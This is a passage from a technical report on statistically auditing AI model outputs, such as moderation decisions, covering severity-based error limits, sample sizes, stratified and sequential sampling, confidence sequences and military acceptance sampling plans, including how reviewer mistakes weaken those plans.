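Neither the models nor the human reviewers meet a limit of 50 missed violations. Leaving sampling error aside, only Model B passes a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. It misses 31% of violations, compared with 30% for the reviewers and 40% for Model A. Only Model A meets the outcome standard, because fewer people see a violation when it is used.

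Until an organisation measures its reviewers' errors, it can apply only an absolute limit. After that, non-inferiority seems a reasonable minimum for ordinary errors. Counting misses is not enough, though, when some do much more harm than others. Model B would pass a non-inferiority test and still expose more people to violations than the reviewers did.

### Separate limits for minor, major and critical errors

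The Department of Defense standard sorts defects into three classes. A critical defect is likely to create a hazard for people who use or depend on the product, or to stop a major item such as a ship or aircraft from performing its function. A major defect is likely to cause a failure or make the product materially less usable. A minor defect has little effect on use. Inspectors can set a different AQL for each class, and they decide separately for each when to tighten or relax inspection.

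A moderation team could do the same. Each of the two models below misses 80 of 200 violations. If they also raise the same 196 false alarms, each agrees with the reference judgment 97.24% of the time.

| Class | Violations | Most misses allowed | Model C misses | Model D misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as spam | 150 | 100 | 78 | 60 |
| Major, such as scams | 45 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Critical, such as credible threats of violence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
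| Total | 200 | | 80 | 80 |

Model C meets all three limits, while Model D fails two of them and misses four of the five threats. An agreement rate counts a missed threat and a missed advertisement equally. If a missed violation costs $5, $200 or $50,000 depending on its class, Model C's misses cost $790 a week and Model D's cost $203,500. Checking the passed messages costs $4,842, so by the break-even rule, it is cheaper to leave Model C's unchecked and to check all of Model D's.

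In a report to one factory's management, Deming recommended abolishing the distinction between major and minor defects, except possibly in the quality audit. He described workers who saw no reason to worry about a minor defect because the inspector would deal with it. His recommendation is good advice for the engineers who improve a model, since they should want to fix every kind of error. Deciding how much to check is closer to an audit, so his exception probably covers it.

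### Why critical errors stay out of sampling

Organisations usually have people check every case in which an error could be critical or irreversible. Acceptance sampling starts from a tolerated error rate above zero, and the lowest AQL in the Department of Defense plans is 0.01%. Even at that rate, about one missed threat a week among the 9,684 passed messages, or 50 a year, would count as satisfactory. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), has a separate clause headed "Special reservation for critical classes of nonconformities".

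Samples are also likely to miss rare errors. A random sample of 500 passed messages would contain none of Model D's four missed threats about 81% of the time. The next section works out how many checks are needed to show that an error is rare. Even when a sample does catch a missed threat, the moderation team cannot undo any harm it has already caused, whereas a factory can hold back a batch that fails inspection.

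Irreversible actions are fairly easy to keep out of sampling because the organisation knows what the model is about to do. It can require a person's approval before the model permanently closes an account or deletes a database. Missed threats are harder to keep out because nobody knows which of the messages the model passed contain them. A team can have people review every message that a second, deliberately oversensitive model flags as a possible threat, and accept many false alarms. People should judge these cases blind where possible.

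### Legal minimums

Some human oversight of high-risk AI systems is compulsory in the EU, whatever the error rate. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, whose current wording is on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the output or stop the system, and providers must help them stay aware of automation bias. The article does not generally require a person to check every output, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

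The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties without changing the wording of Article 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product safety law, though the Commission may limit some duties where that law already gives equivalent protection. Systems in use before their date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

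Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. An organisation that removes the last human reviewer from loan refusals, for example, may therefore bring those decisions under Article 22, however accurate its model is.

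The European Commission has proposed changes to the article. An early compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

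## How many checks it takes to show that errors are rare

Once an organisation has chosen a limit for its model's error rate, it has to show that the rate is below that limit. It needs an upper bound as well as the error rate in a sample, because a worse model could have produced the same sample by luck. The upper bound is the highest error rate still plausible given what reviewers found.

### Exact bounds

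Suppose reviewers check 100 random outputs and agree with the model on 97. If every disagreement is a model error, the observed error rate is 3%. The usual textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.3% to 6.3%. This formula works poorly when a sample contains only a few errors. Here the lower limit is impossible, because an error rate can't be negative, and the upper limit is too low.

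The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. If reviewers find three errors in 100 checks, its limits are 0.6% and 8.5%. At an error rate of 8.5%, reviewers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding three errors or fewer, and at 0.6% they would have only a 2.5% chance of finding three or more. On 10,000 messages a week, the limits correspond to about 60 and 850 errors.

If reviewers check *n* outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from the probability that a model with error rate *p* gets *n* outputs right in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After 300 checks without an error, a team can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. To show that errors are rarer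 than one in a million, it would need about three million checks without an error, which would take about 115 years at 500 checks a week.

The table gives the number of checks needed for 95% confidence that the error rate is below each limit.

| Error limit | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
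| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

The team must fix the number of checks in advance. If it plans 299 checks and finds an error, it can't continue to 473 and use the next column, for reasons explained below.

The same formula gives the chance of catching a problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits in which staff at AI companies must explain work that AI did for them. If a quarter of projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if only 5% would fail. If 17 audits find no failures, that rules out only failure rates above about 16%, at 95% confidence.

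These figures hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, as testers did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, 300 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 7%.

### Why overall agreement says little about missed violations

In the worked example, 2% of messages are violations, so 300 random messages contain about six. If the model agrees with blind reviewers on all 300, its error rate is probably below 1%. But a model that missed half of all violations and raised no false alarms would have an error rate of 1%, so perfect agreement on 300 messages barely rules out a sensitivity of 50%. The violations alone give a similar result, since a model that catches all six could still have a sensitivity as low as 61%.

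How well a sample can test a model's sensitivity depends on how many violations it contains. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, calculated how many relevant documents a search must find in a random sample of them to show that it finds at least 80% overall. At 95% confidence, it must find all 14 of 14, 45 of 50 or 135 of 158. The same numbers apply to showing that a moderation model catches at least 80% of violations. If 2% of messages are violations, a team would have to check about 700 random messages to get 14 violations, 2,500 to get 50 and 7,900 to get 158. With the smallest sample, however, a model with a sensitivity of 90% would catch all 14 violations only 23% of the time.

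### Sampling from the passed outputs

To learn how much the filter missed, the team has to sample the messages it passed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the selected items alone cannot put any useful limit on what a filter missed, so checking more flagged messages doesn't help.

Lawyers have for years used random samples to check how much they missed. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions, and software picks out the ones most worth reading. When the reviewers think they have found nearly all the relevant documents, they draw a random sample from the unread ones and count how many are relevant. Lawyers call this check an elusion test. It estimates "elusion", the share of unread documents that are relevant, which is the same as the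 false omission rate.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, used a model to exclude records. People rechecked 207 of the exclusions and found one mistake, a rate of 0.48% with an exact 95% interval from 0.01% to 2.66%. The 1,860 exclusions that nobody rechecked therefore probably included about nine mistakes, but there could have been anywhere from none to 50. The review estimates that about four of the nine records would have qualified for inclusion, enough in the worst case to turn one narrow majority (42 of 83 studies) into a minority. An organisation that can't check a larger sample could at least make a similar estimate of the harm if the error rate were at the upper bound.

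Document reviewers have sometimes relied on a standard sample size instead. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation on the number 2399", the sample size that estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is too wide for a team whose limit is 1%. The margin is narrower when violations are rare, but it is still too wide in the worked example. A sample of 2,399 passed messages would contain about 20 violations, and the interval would run from 0.5% to 1.3%, which includes the 1% limit.

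The true false omission rate in the example is 0.83%, which meets a limit of 1%. Showing this takes many checks because the two numbers are close. The table gives the number of passed messages a team must check to have at least an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

| True false omission rate | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 473 |
| 0.25% | 773 |
| 0.5% | about 1,900 |
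| 0.83% | about 19,000 |

Nineteen thousand checks is nearly two weeks of passed messages. To make the claim about just one week, the team needs to check about 6,400 of that week's 9,684, since each check also reduces the number of messages left in doubt. Either way, sampling saves little work compared with reading everything. The team would do better to improve the model or accept that its evidence supports only a looser limit.

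A team may find it more natural to set the limit as a number of missed violations. If reviewers find none in their sample, about 355 checks rule out 80 or more missed violations in the week, and about 2,500 rule out ten or more. Ruling out even one takes 9,200 checks, or 95% of the passed messages. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no other way of choosing which messages to check can do much better. Even if the team also labels everything the model flagged, the number of checks must grow roughly in proportion to the number of passed items divided by the number of misses to be ruled out.

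Even a model that meets the 1% limit may be poor at finding violations. In the worked example, a false omission rate just under 1% would mean that the model misses about 97 violations a week and catches 120, a sensitivity of only 55%.

### Stratified sampling

A team usually wants to check both flagged and passed messages, but not in the proportions in which they occur. In stratified sampling, it divides the messages into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It then weights each group's result by the group's share of all messages:

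overall estimate = sum of (group's share of all messages × rate found in that group).

Suppose the team checks 100 flagged messages and 400 passed ones, and finds 38 violations among the flagged messages and three among the passed. Flagged messages are 3.16% of the total and passed ones 96.84%, so the estimated base rate is 0.0316 × 0.38 + 0.9684 × 0.0075 = 1.9%. Without the weights, the team would calculate 41/500 = 8.2%, about four times the weighted estimate. The unweighted agreement rate would also be wrong, at 87% instead of 97.3%.

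Sampling is most efficient when the team takes more checks from groups that are large or whose results vary a lot. Suppose the model has low confidence in 1,000 of its passed messages, which contain 60 of the 80 missed violations, while the other 8,684 contain 20. If the team takes about 36% of its checks from the low-confidence group, 560 checks estimate the false omission rate as precisely as 1,000 checks drawn at random from all passed messages. The team still has to sample the other group because it contains a quarter of the missed violations.

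In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tested the method on three LLMs that graded how relevant documents were to search queries. They measured how many human labels it took to estimate the average size of the models' errors to within 0.05 points. Grouping documents by the model's grade cut the number of labels needed by 12% to 76%. Also using the model's probability for its grade raised the largest reduction to 86%.

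On one collection, stratifying increased the number of human labels needed to estimate kappa. With two strata, the number for Mistral 7B rose from about 1,300 to about 3,000. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to lopsided groups, since the models had marked over 85% of the documents as irrelevant. The split is even more lopsided in moderation, which is another reason to measure missed violations directly rather than through kappa. Their procedure also relies on the textbook interval, so its savings may not hold where a group contains only a few errors.

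Kim found smaller savings from varying the share of human ratings between groups. When the model predicted 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 10% in the other, varying the share cut the human work by at most 12.9%. With more ordinary figures of 60% and 30%, it saved barely 2%.

### Combining human checks with the model's judgments

The methods so far use human labels alone, or use the model's answers only to decide what people check. Prediction-powered inference, mentioned earlier as a way to correct an AI judge's average, also uses the model's judgments on messages nobody checked:

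estimate = average model judgment on all outputs + average of (human judgment − model judgment) on the checked outputs.

People must check a random subset. The method works even if the model's judgments are biased, because the second part of the formula measures the bias and removes it.

In the worked example, a violation counts as 1 and a harmless message as 0. The model flags 3.16% of the 10,000 messages. Reviewers check 500 random messages blind and find four violations that the model missed and ten false alarms. The correction is (4 − 10)/500 = −1.2 percentage points, so the estimated base rate is 3.16 − 1.2 = 1.96%, close to the true 2%.

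That close result is partly luck, because the estimate has a margin of about 1.5 points either way. If the team had ignored the model and used only the ten violations reviewers found in the sample, the margin would have been about 1.2 points. The model's judgments made the estimate less precise because 14 of them were wrong in a sample with only ten violations.

A refinement called power tuning prevents this by multiplying every model judgment in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the checked outputs. At a weight of 0 the model's judgments have no effect, and at a weight of 1 the formula is unchanged. In this example the best weight is about 0.35, which reduces the margin to 1.1 points.

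The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the model's judgments and the human ones. If people check *n* of *N* outputs, the result is about as precise as

*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

human labels alone. The model in the worked example agrees with reviewers 97% of the time, but its ρ² is only 0.22, so 500 human labels do the work of about 630.

In simulations, Arawjo found that a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label worth about 1.5 labels used without the judge, and one with a ρ² of 0.6 made it worth about 2.3. At 0.2 the gain could be as small as 6%, and Arawjo advises against using a judge below that level. For yes/no judgments, a ρ² of 0.2 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.43, so the model in the example, with a kappa of 0.45, is only just worth including. Collecting more judgments from a weak model hardly helps. Kim calculates that with a ρ² of 0.1, a team needs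 95 human ratings alongside 200 model ratings, or 92 alongside 400, to match the precision of 100 human ratings. With a ρ² of 0.8, it needs 33 human ratings alongside 200 model ratings, or 25 alongside 400.

A team that already reviews every flagged message can estimate missed violations more precisely by spending all 500 checks on messages the model passed, which gives a margin of roughly 80 violations. The team could instead subtract the 120 violations the model caught from the estimated total, but that total's margin of 1.1 points is 110 violations in 10,000 messages, more than the 80 the model actually missed. Checking only passed messages is also simpler, though the margin is still wide. Prediction-powered inference is more useful for average essay marks or quality scores, where a good model can predict much of the variation.

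If the model matches people on all 30 checked outputs, the correction is zero, as if the model made no errors. But by the rule of three, its error rate could be almost 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the labelled set, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing this. Arawjo also warns against using the same labelled cases to adjust the model's instructions and then to measure its errors, because the model will do unusually well on those cases.

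### Why a team can't stop when the results look good

The rule of three can support an error rate below 3% after 100 checks without an error, but only if those 100 checks were chosen in advance, not picked as the best run in a long series. Suppose a manager instead decides to cut review as soon as reviewers agree with the model 100 times in a row. A model that is wrong 5% of the time will eventually produce such a run, after about 3,400 checks on average, or about seven weeks at 500 checks a week.

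Repeating a test until the model passes has the same flaw. In document review, some teams sample the unread documents and stop if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they keep reviewing and sample again later. Lewis and colleagues explain that this process tends to stop when a sample happens to look better than the whole collection. If 1% of passed messages are violations, a single sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. A team that draws a new sample each week has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean sample within ten weeks, and a 93% chance within a year.

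The bias exists even when the estimate improves steadily. Lewis and colleagues describe a search that should stop once it has found half of the relevant documents. The team tracks ten relevant documents chosen at random and stops when the search has found five of them. On average, the search will have found only about 45% of all relevant documents by then. Courts have penalised parties for missing such targets.

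A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis being tested were true. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who recalculates the p-value after every check, and stops when it is low enough, will eventually reject even a true hypothesis.

### Confidence sequences

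A team can avoid the problem by fixing the sample size and looking at the results once, but few managers will ignore results that arrive every day. A confidence sequence lets the team look as often as it likes and stop at any time. It is a series of intervals, updated after each check, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a claim, such as "at least 1% of passed messages are violations". The odds are set so that if the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the gambler then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler reaches $20, the team can reject the claim with 95% confidence, no matter how often it checked the results along the way.

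For example, each harmless message might multiply the gambler's money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each violation might cut it to a fifth. The gambler then reaches $20 after 373 harmless messages in a row, and each violation adds about 200 more checks. A fixed sample would have needed only 299 harmless messages, but a single violation would have made it fail. To get a full confidence sequence, the team makes such bets against every possible violation rate and keeps the rates against which the gambler has never reached $20.

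Even with continuous looking, it takes many checks to show that an error rate is below the limit when the two are close. When the true rate is 0.83% and the limit is 1%, even the best-chosen bets take about 18,500 checks on average. The guarantee covers only the effect of repeated looking. If the messages change while the team is checking them, the sequence may describe an outdated rate.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence sequence with AI judgments. The method sends an item to a person more often when the human answer is hard to predict. Every item keeps some minimum chance of selection, and the calculation gives more weight to answers from items that were unlikely to be chosen. The guarantee holds even if the AI judges are biased. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which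 of two chatbots gave the better answer, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. A team that fixes its sample size and checks the result only once needs at most about 385 human labels for a 95% interval of that width, so being able to stop at any time can require many more labels.

Ham and colleagues go further by using the test to choose whether the next item goes to the AI judge, to a person, or to the judge and then a person. In their simulations, this cost up to 39% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. It saved little when human checks were very cheap or very expensive.

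### Auditing by value and searching for weak spots

In a risk-limiting audit, the auditor keeps checking until the remaining uncertainty is below a limit set in advance. Election officials use such audits to confirm announced results. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to company accounts, where the auditor estimates what fraction of the money is misstated. After checking each transaction, the auditor updates a confidence sequence for that fraction, and stops when the interval is narrow enough.

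The auditor draws transactions with probability proportional to their value. Suppose a company has ten invoices of $50,000 and 500 of $1,000, so each group holds half of the money. A simple random sample of 50 would include about one large invoice. Under weighted sampling, each large invoice is 50 times as likely to be drawn as a small one, and checking all ten covers half of the money. A moderation team could likewise weight messages by views, so that its limit applied to how often people see violations.

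Shekhar and colleagues narrow the interval using an AI system's predictions of which transactions are misstated, and the auditor doesn't have to trust those predictions. If they are unrelated to the real errors, the method gradually stops using them, and the guarantee holds either way. This suits an auditor who moves to a new company, where nobody knows how accurate the AI will be. Most of their tests used simulated accounts, so it is uncertain how many checks the method would save in real audits.

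When a model does badly on one small group, a random sample may contain too few cases from that group to show it. Zhou and colleagues therefore let an auditor search for the worst group, choosing each case based on earlier results. They tested this on an AI system that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The system's overall agreement with people was 88%, above the required 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that didn't know the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In their experiments, as few as 20 checks were sometimes enough for a statistically sound conclusion.

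Failing a model this way can be quick, but passing one takes longer and proves less. Zhou and colleagues show that no valid test can reliably pass a model before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance. The checks also can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because the auditor deliberately picked difficult cases. A pass means only that this auditor didn't find a weakness. In simulations where the model had a weakness, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed it.

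## Acceptance sampling plans

A confidence bound describes outputs a team has already sampled, but the model keeps producing new ones. Once people stop checking every output, someone has to decide regularly whether to accept the latest ones without full review. Acceptance sampling bases that decision on a small random sample, with known risks of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting them.

The method comes from Bell Laboratories. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out to place "a definite barrier in the path of material of defective quality" at the lowest inspection cost. During the Second World War, the US Army, the Navy and a research group at Columbia University each developed plans. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the military merged these into one standard in 1950, and the international standard descends from it. This report uses the 1989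 edition, *MIL STD 105E*, which is the Department of Defense standard mentioned earlier.

### How a plan works

A single sampling plan consists of a sample size *n* and an acceptance number *c*. Reviewers check *n* outputs chosen at random from a batch. If they find *c* errors or fewer, the team accepts the batch without reading the rest; otherwise, the team rejects it.

Suppose the team in the worked example divides a week's 9,684 passed messages into five batches of just under 2,000. An error here is a violation that the model passed. The team chooses an acceptance quality limit (AQL) of 1%, meaning it considers a long-run error rate of up to 1% satisfactory. For batches of 1,201 to 3,200 at the usual inspection level, the standard's tables give a sample of 125 and an acceptance number of 3. QCADVISOR's (2023) copy of the international tables gives the same plan. Sample sizes grow much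 more slowly than batch sizes, to 200 for a batch of 10,000 and 800 for one of 500,000.

When a factory rejected a batch, the 1963 edition of the US Department of Defense standard let the supplier resubmit it only after re-examining every item and removing or correcting the defective ones. The moderation team's equivalent is to read the other 1,875 or so messages. The 1963 edition also let the buyer reject a whole batch over one critical defect. Similarly, a team could tolerate three missed spam messages in a sample but reject the batch if it found a single missed threat.

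### The operating characteristic curve

If *p* is the error rate, a sample of 125 contains *m* = 125*p* errors on average. The probability of accepting the batch is approximately

e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6).

The four terms in brackets correspond to finding zero, one, two and three errors. The formula is the Poisson approximation, which the standard also uses for samples larger than 80. At an error rate of 1%, *m* is 1.25 and the probability of finding three or fewer errors is 0.96.

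The table repeats the calculation for other error rates. Its last two columns assume that people read every rejected batch in full and correct every error they see.

| Error rate in the batch | Batches accepted | Average error rate left after review | Average checks per 2,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.6% | 0.47% | 132 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.90% | 197 |
| 2% | 76% | 1.42% | 580 |
| 3% | 48% | 1.36% | 1,093 |
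| 5% | 13% | 0.61% | 1,756 |
| 8% | 1% | 0.08% | 1,981 |

Plotting the second column against the first gives the operating characteristic curve. A perfect plan would accept every batch up to the limit and none beyond it, so its curve would drop vertically. The curve for a plan based on a real sample slopes, which creates two risks.

The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch that is good enough. Here it is 4% at the AQL, and when it happens, people read about 1,875 messages unnecessarily. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad batch. The limiting quality is the error rate at which this risk falls to a chosen level, usually 10% or 5%. For this plan it is about 5.3% at a risk of 10% and 6.2% at a risk of 5%.

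A larger sample makes the curve steeper. For the same batches and AQL, the standard also includes a lighter plan (*n* = 50, *c* = 1) and a heavier one (*n* = 200, *c* = 5). The lighter plan accepts 91% of batches with 1% errors and 29% of batches with 5% errors. The heavier plan accepts 98% and 7% of these batches, respectively.

An organisation that worries more about missed violations than about extra reading should choose its plan by limiting quality instead of AQL. This can add a lot of reading. The team could check 230 messages and accept the batch only if all were harmless, which would give at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch with 1% errors. But the model in the worked example has an error rate of 0.83%, so only about 15% of its batches would pass and people would read most of the messages.

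### What an accepted batch can still contain

A plan with an AQL of 1% can accept batches with more than 1% errors. It accepts three quarters of batches with a 2% error rate, and a sample with three errors in 125 (2.4%) passes. According to the US Department of Defense, the AQL describes what to expect from a series of batches, and only if inspectors also follow the rules for changing plans, which the next section covers. A series gives more protection than a single batch. If the error rate rises to 2% and stays there, the team has a 75% chance of rejecting at least one of the week's five batches.

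The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad batch gets accepted, which can similarly be mistaken for the chance that an accepted batch is bad. The latter depends on how many of the incoming batches are bad. If half of the batches have 0.5% errors and half have 3%, about a third of the accepted batches will have 3% errors.

The plan can limit the average outgoing quality, which is the error rate that remains over many batches after people have fully checked and corrected the rejected ones. As the incoming error rate increases, this average rises and then falls (third column of the table), because worse batches are more likely to be read in full. Its highest value, the average outgoing quality limit, is about 1.5% for this plan and occurs when the incoming error rate is about 2.4%. If reviewers find every error in what they read, the long-run average can't exceed this limit at any constant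 incoming error rate.

In an ordinary week, the moderation team would accept 98% of its batches and read about 800 messages instead of 9,684, but about 73 of the 80 missed violations would remain. The plan mainly protects against a sudden increase in errors. If a campaign raised the base rate to 10%, the model would miss 400 violations, and 4.3% of passed messages would be errors. The team would then accept only 21% of the batches and read about 7,400 messages, and about 80 of the missed violations would remain.

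The best argument for acceptance sampling is that it protects a team in weeks when the error rate is not stable. This answers part of Deming's objection that sampling is never the cheapest choice when the error rate is stable and known. But sampling provides this protection only if the organisation can find people to read 7,400 messages at short notice.

### Double and sequential plans

Reviewers can often recognize a very good or very bad batch before they have checked 125 messages, and double sampling lets them stop early when they do. The standard's matching double plan starts with 80 messages. The team accepts the batch if it finds at most one error and rejects it if it finds four or more. If it finds two or three, it checks another 80 messages and accepts the batch if there are no more than four errors in total across both samples.

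This plan accepts about 98% of batches with 1% errors and 14% of those with 5%, close to the single plan's 96% and 13%. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a set of teaching slides, gives the formula for the average sample number, the number of checks that a plan needs on average:

average sample number = first sample + second sample × probability of needing it.

At an error rate of 1%, the team needs the second sample 18% of the time, so the average is 80 + 80 × 0.18 ≈ 95 checks. The average never rises above about 118 at any error rate.

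The statistician Abraham Wald extended the idea with a sequential test, in which the team decides after each check whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. Like the gambler in the previous section, the team multiplies a running score after every result. The score is the probability of the results so far if the error rate is 5%, divided by their probability if it is 1%. Each error multiplies it by 5, and each correct judgment by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The team rejects the batch when the score is high enough and accepts it when the score is low enough.

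With limits set for roughly the same risks as the single plan, the team accepts after 49 correct judgments in a row, and each error adds about 40 checks to that number. The team rejects if a third error occurs within the first 44 checks. The test takes about 75 checks on average when the true error rate is 1% or 5%, which is 40% fewer than the single plan. It takes longer when the true rate is between the two, because the results don't clearly support either one.

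Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, applied these methods to labels in datasets used to train AI. They found that acceptance sampling needed up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. The largest savings came from a sequential test capped at the single plan's sample size, where it applies that plan's acceptance number.

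The plans were tested on two datasets with known errors. In one, a collection of news text with names labelled, 6.4% of sentences contained a mistake. A strict plan, designed to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 3%, rejected almost every sample. The sequential test needed 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a single sampling plan and at least 803 for a confidence interval.

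The other dataset, film reviews labelled positive or negative, had an error rate of 2.0%. This is between the strict plan's two limits, so the results were inconclusive. The table shows the average number of checks under a more relaxed plan, designed to accept an error rate of 2% and reject one of 5%.

| Method | Checks |
|---|---|
| Sequential test with a cap | 155 |
| Confidence interval | 260 or 501, depending on the error rate assumed in advance |
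| Single sample | 305 |
| Sequential test without a cap | 620 |

A sequential test without a cap can require twice as much review as the single sampling plan it was meant to improve on. A single sampling plan is also not always better than a confidence interval.

The comparison is also between a yes/no decision and an estimate, which is more informative. An organisation considering a further cut in review will want to know the error rate, which it can estimate by combining the samples from many batches. Stopping inspection early distorts that estimate, so Klie and colleagues follow textbook advice to finish at least the first sample in a double plan. For a moderation team, saving 30 to 50 checks per batch is probably not worth a more complicated procedure and a less reliable record.

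### What counts as a batch

The US Department of Defense requires each batch to contain, as far as practical, items of one type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. The equivalent for AI outputs is a batch from one version of the model, with the same instructions and policy, over a short period, so a new version should start a new batch.

Large batches need fewer checks overall, but they can make a bad period easier to miss. Suppose the error rate is 5% in one of the week's five batches and 0.5% in the other four. The team has an 87% chance of rejecting the bad batch. If it treated the whole week as one batch, the average error rate would be 1.4%, and the standard would require 200 checks with an acceptance number of 5. The team would then have a 93% chance of accepting the whole week's messages, including those from the bad batch.

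Separate batches for small groups have the opposite problem, because the samples are small. In the earlier example of less common languages, the model passed about 980 messages a week, including 18 of the 20 violations. The plan for a batch of that size, 80 checks with an acceptance number of 2, would accept the batch 82% of the time, although the model misses 90% of the violations in those languages. Only 1.8% of the passed messages are errors, so an AQL of 1% is too lenient to expose the problem. The team would need a lower limit and a larger sample for that group.

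### Errors that come in clusters

A model that misclassifies a wording once will often do so again, so one fault can produce many errors. The operating characteristic curve is still valid if reviewers pick individual messages at random from the finished batch, because the model has already judged the messages by then and only the number of errors affects the result.

Sampling messages in groups can make a team more likely to accept a bad batch. Suppose the model passes a batch of 2,000 messages, made up of 80 conversations with 25 messages each, and is wrong about every message in four of those conversations. The error rate is 5%, and a team that sampled 125 messages individually would accept the batch only about one time in eight. Reading five whole conversations also covers 125 messages and is quicker, but the team would miss all four bad conversations, and accept the batch, 77% of the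 time.

Klie and colleagues recommend sampling independent units. For the news text, they sampled whole sentences instead of individual names and counted a sentence as wrong if any label in it was wrong. If moderators need to read whole conversations to judge them, they should likewise treat the batch as 80 conversations instead of 2,000 messages. For a batch of 80, the standard's plan is to check 13 and accept the batch only if none contains an error. That plan would accept this batch 48% of the time. To lower that chance to 13%, the same as when sampling individual messages, the team would have to read about 31 conversations, or 775 messages.

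Because errors can cluster, those found in batches that pass are also worth investigating. Three errors in a sample of 125 suggest about 48 in the batch. If all three have the same cause, the team can search for similar messages and correct those too. The standard has a stricter version of this for batches sampled while they are still being filled. If inspectors reach the rejection number early, they reject what exists so far, and someone must find and correct the cause before a new batch begins.

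### Reviewers who make mistakes

These probabilities assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, replace the true error rate with an apparent one. They calculate it with the same formula used for visible disagreement in the discussion of automation bias. Putting the apparent rate into the acceptance formula shows how reviewer mistakes affect the plan with 125 checks.

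| True error rate | Accepted, perfect reviewers | Accepted, reviewers who catch 70% and wrongly mark 1% | Accepted, reviewers who catch 13.6% and wrongly mark none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 84% | 100% |
| 2% | 76% | 65% | 100% |
| 5% | 13% | 19% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1% | 91% |

In the third column, the reviewers' errors flatten the curve, as Maisano and colleagues say inspection errors generally do. The team rejects good batches four times as often as it should and accepts more of the bad ones. The last column uses the detection rate from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. At that rate the plan is practically useless, accepting 99% of batches with 5% errors when perfect reviewers would accept 13%. It also fails to keep average outgoing quality within the 1.5% limit, because few batches are rejected and reviewers miss most of the errors in those they read in full. An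 incoming error rate of 5% falls only to about 4.95%.

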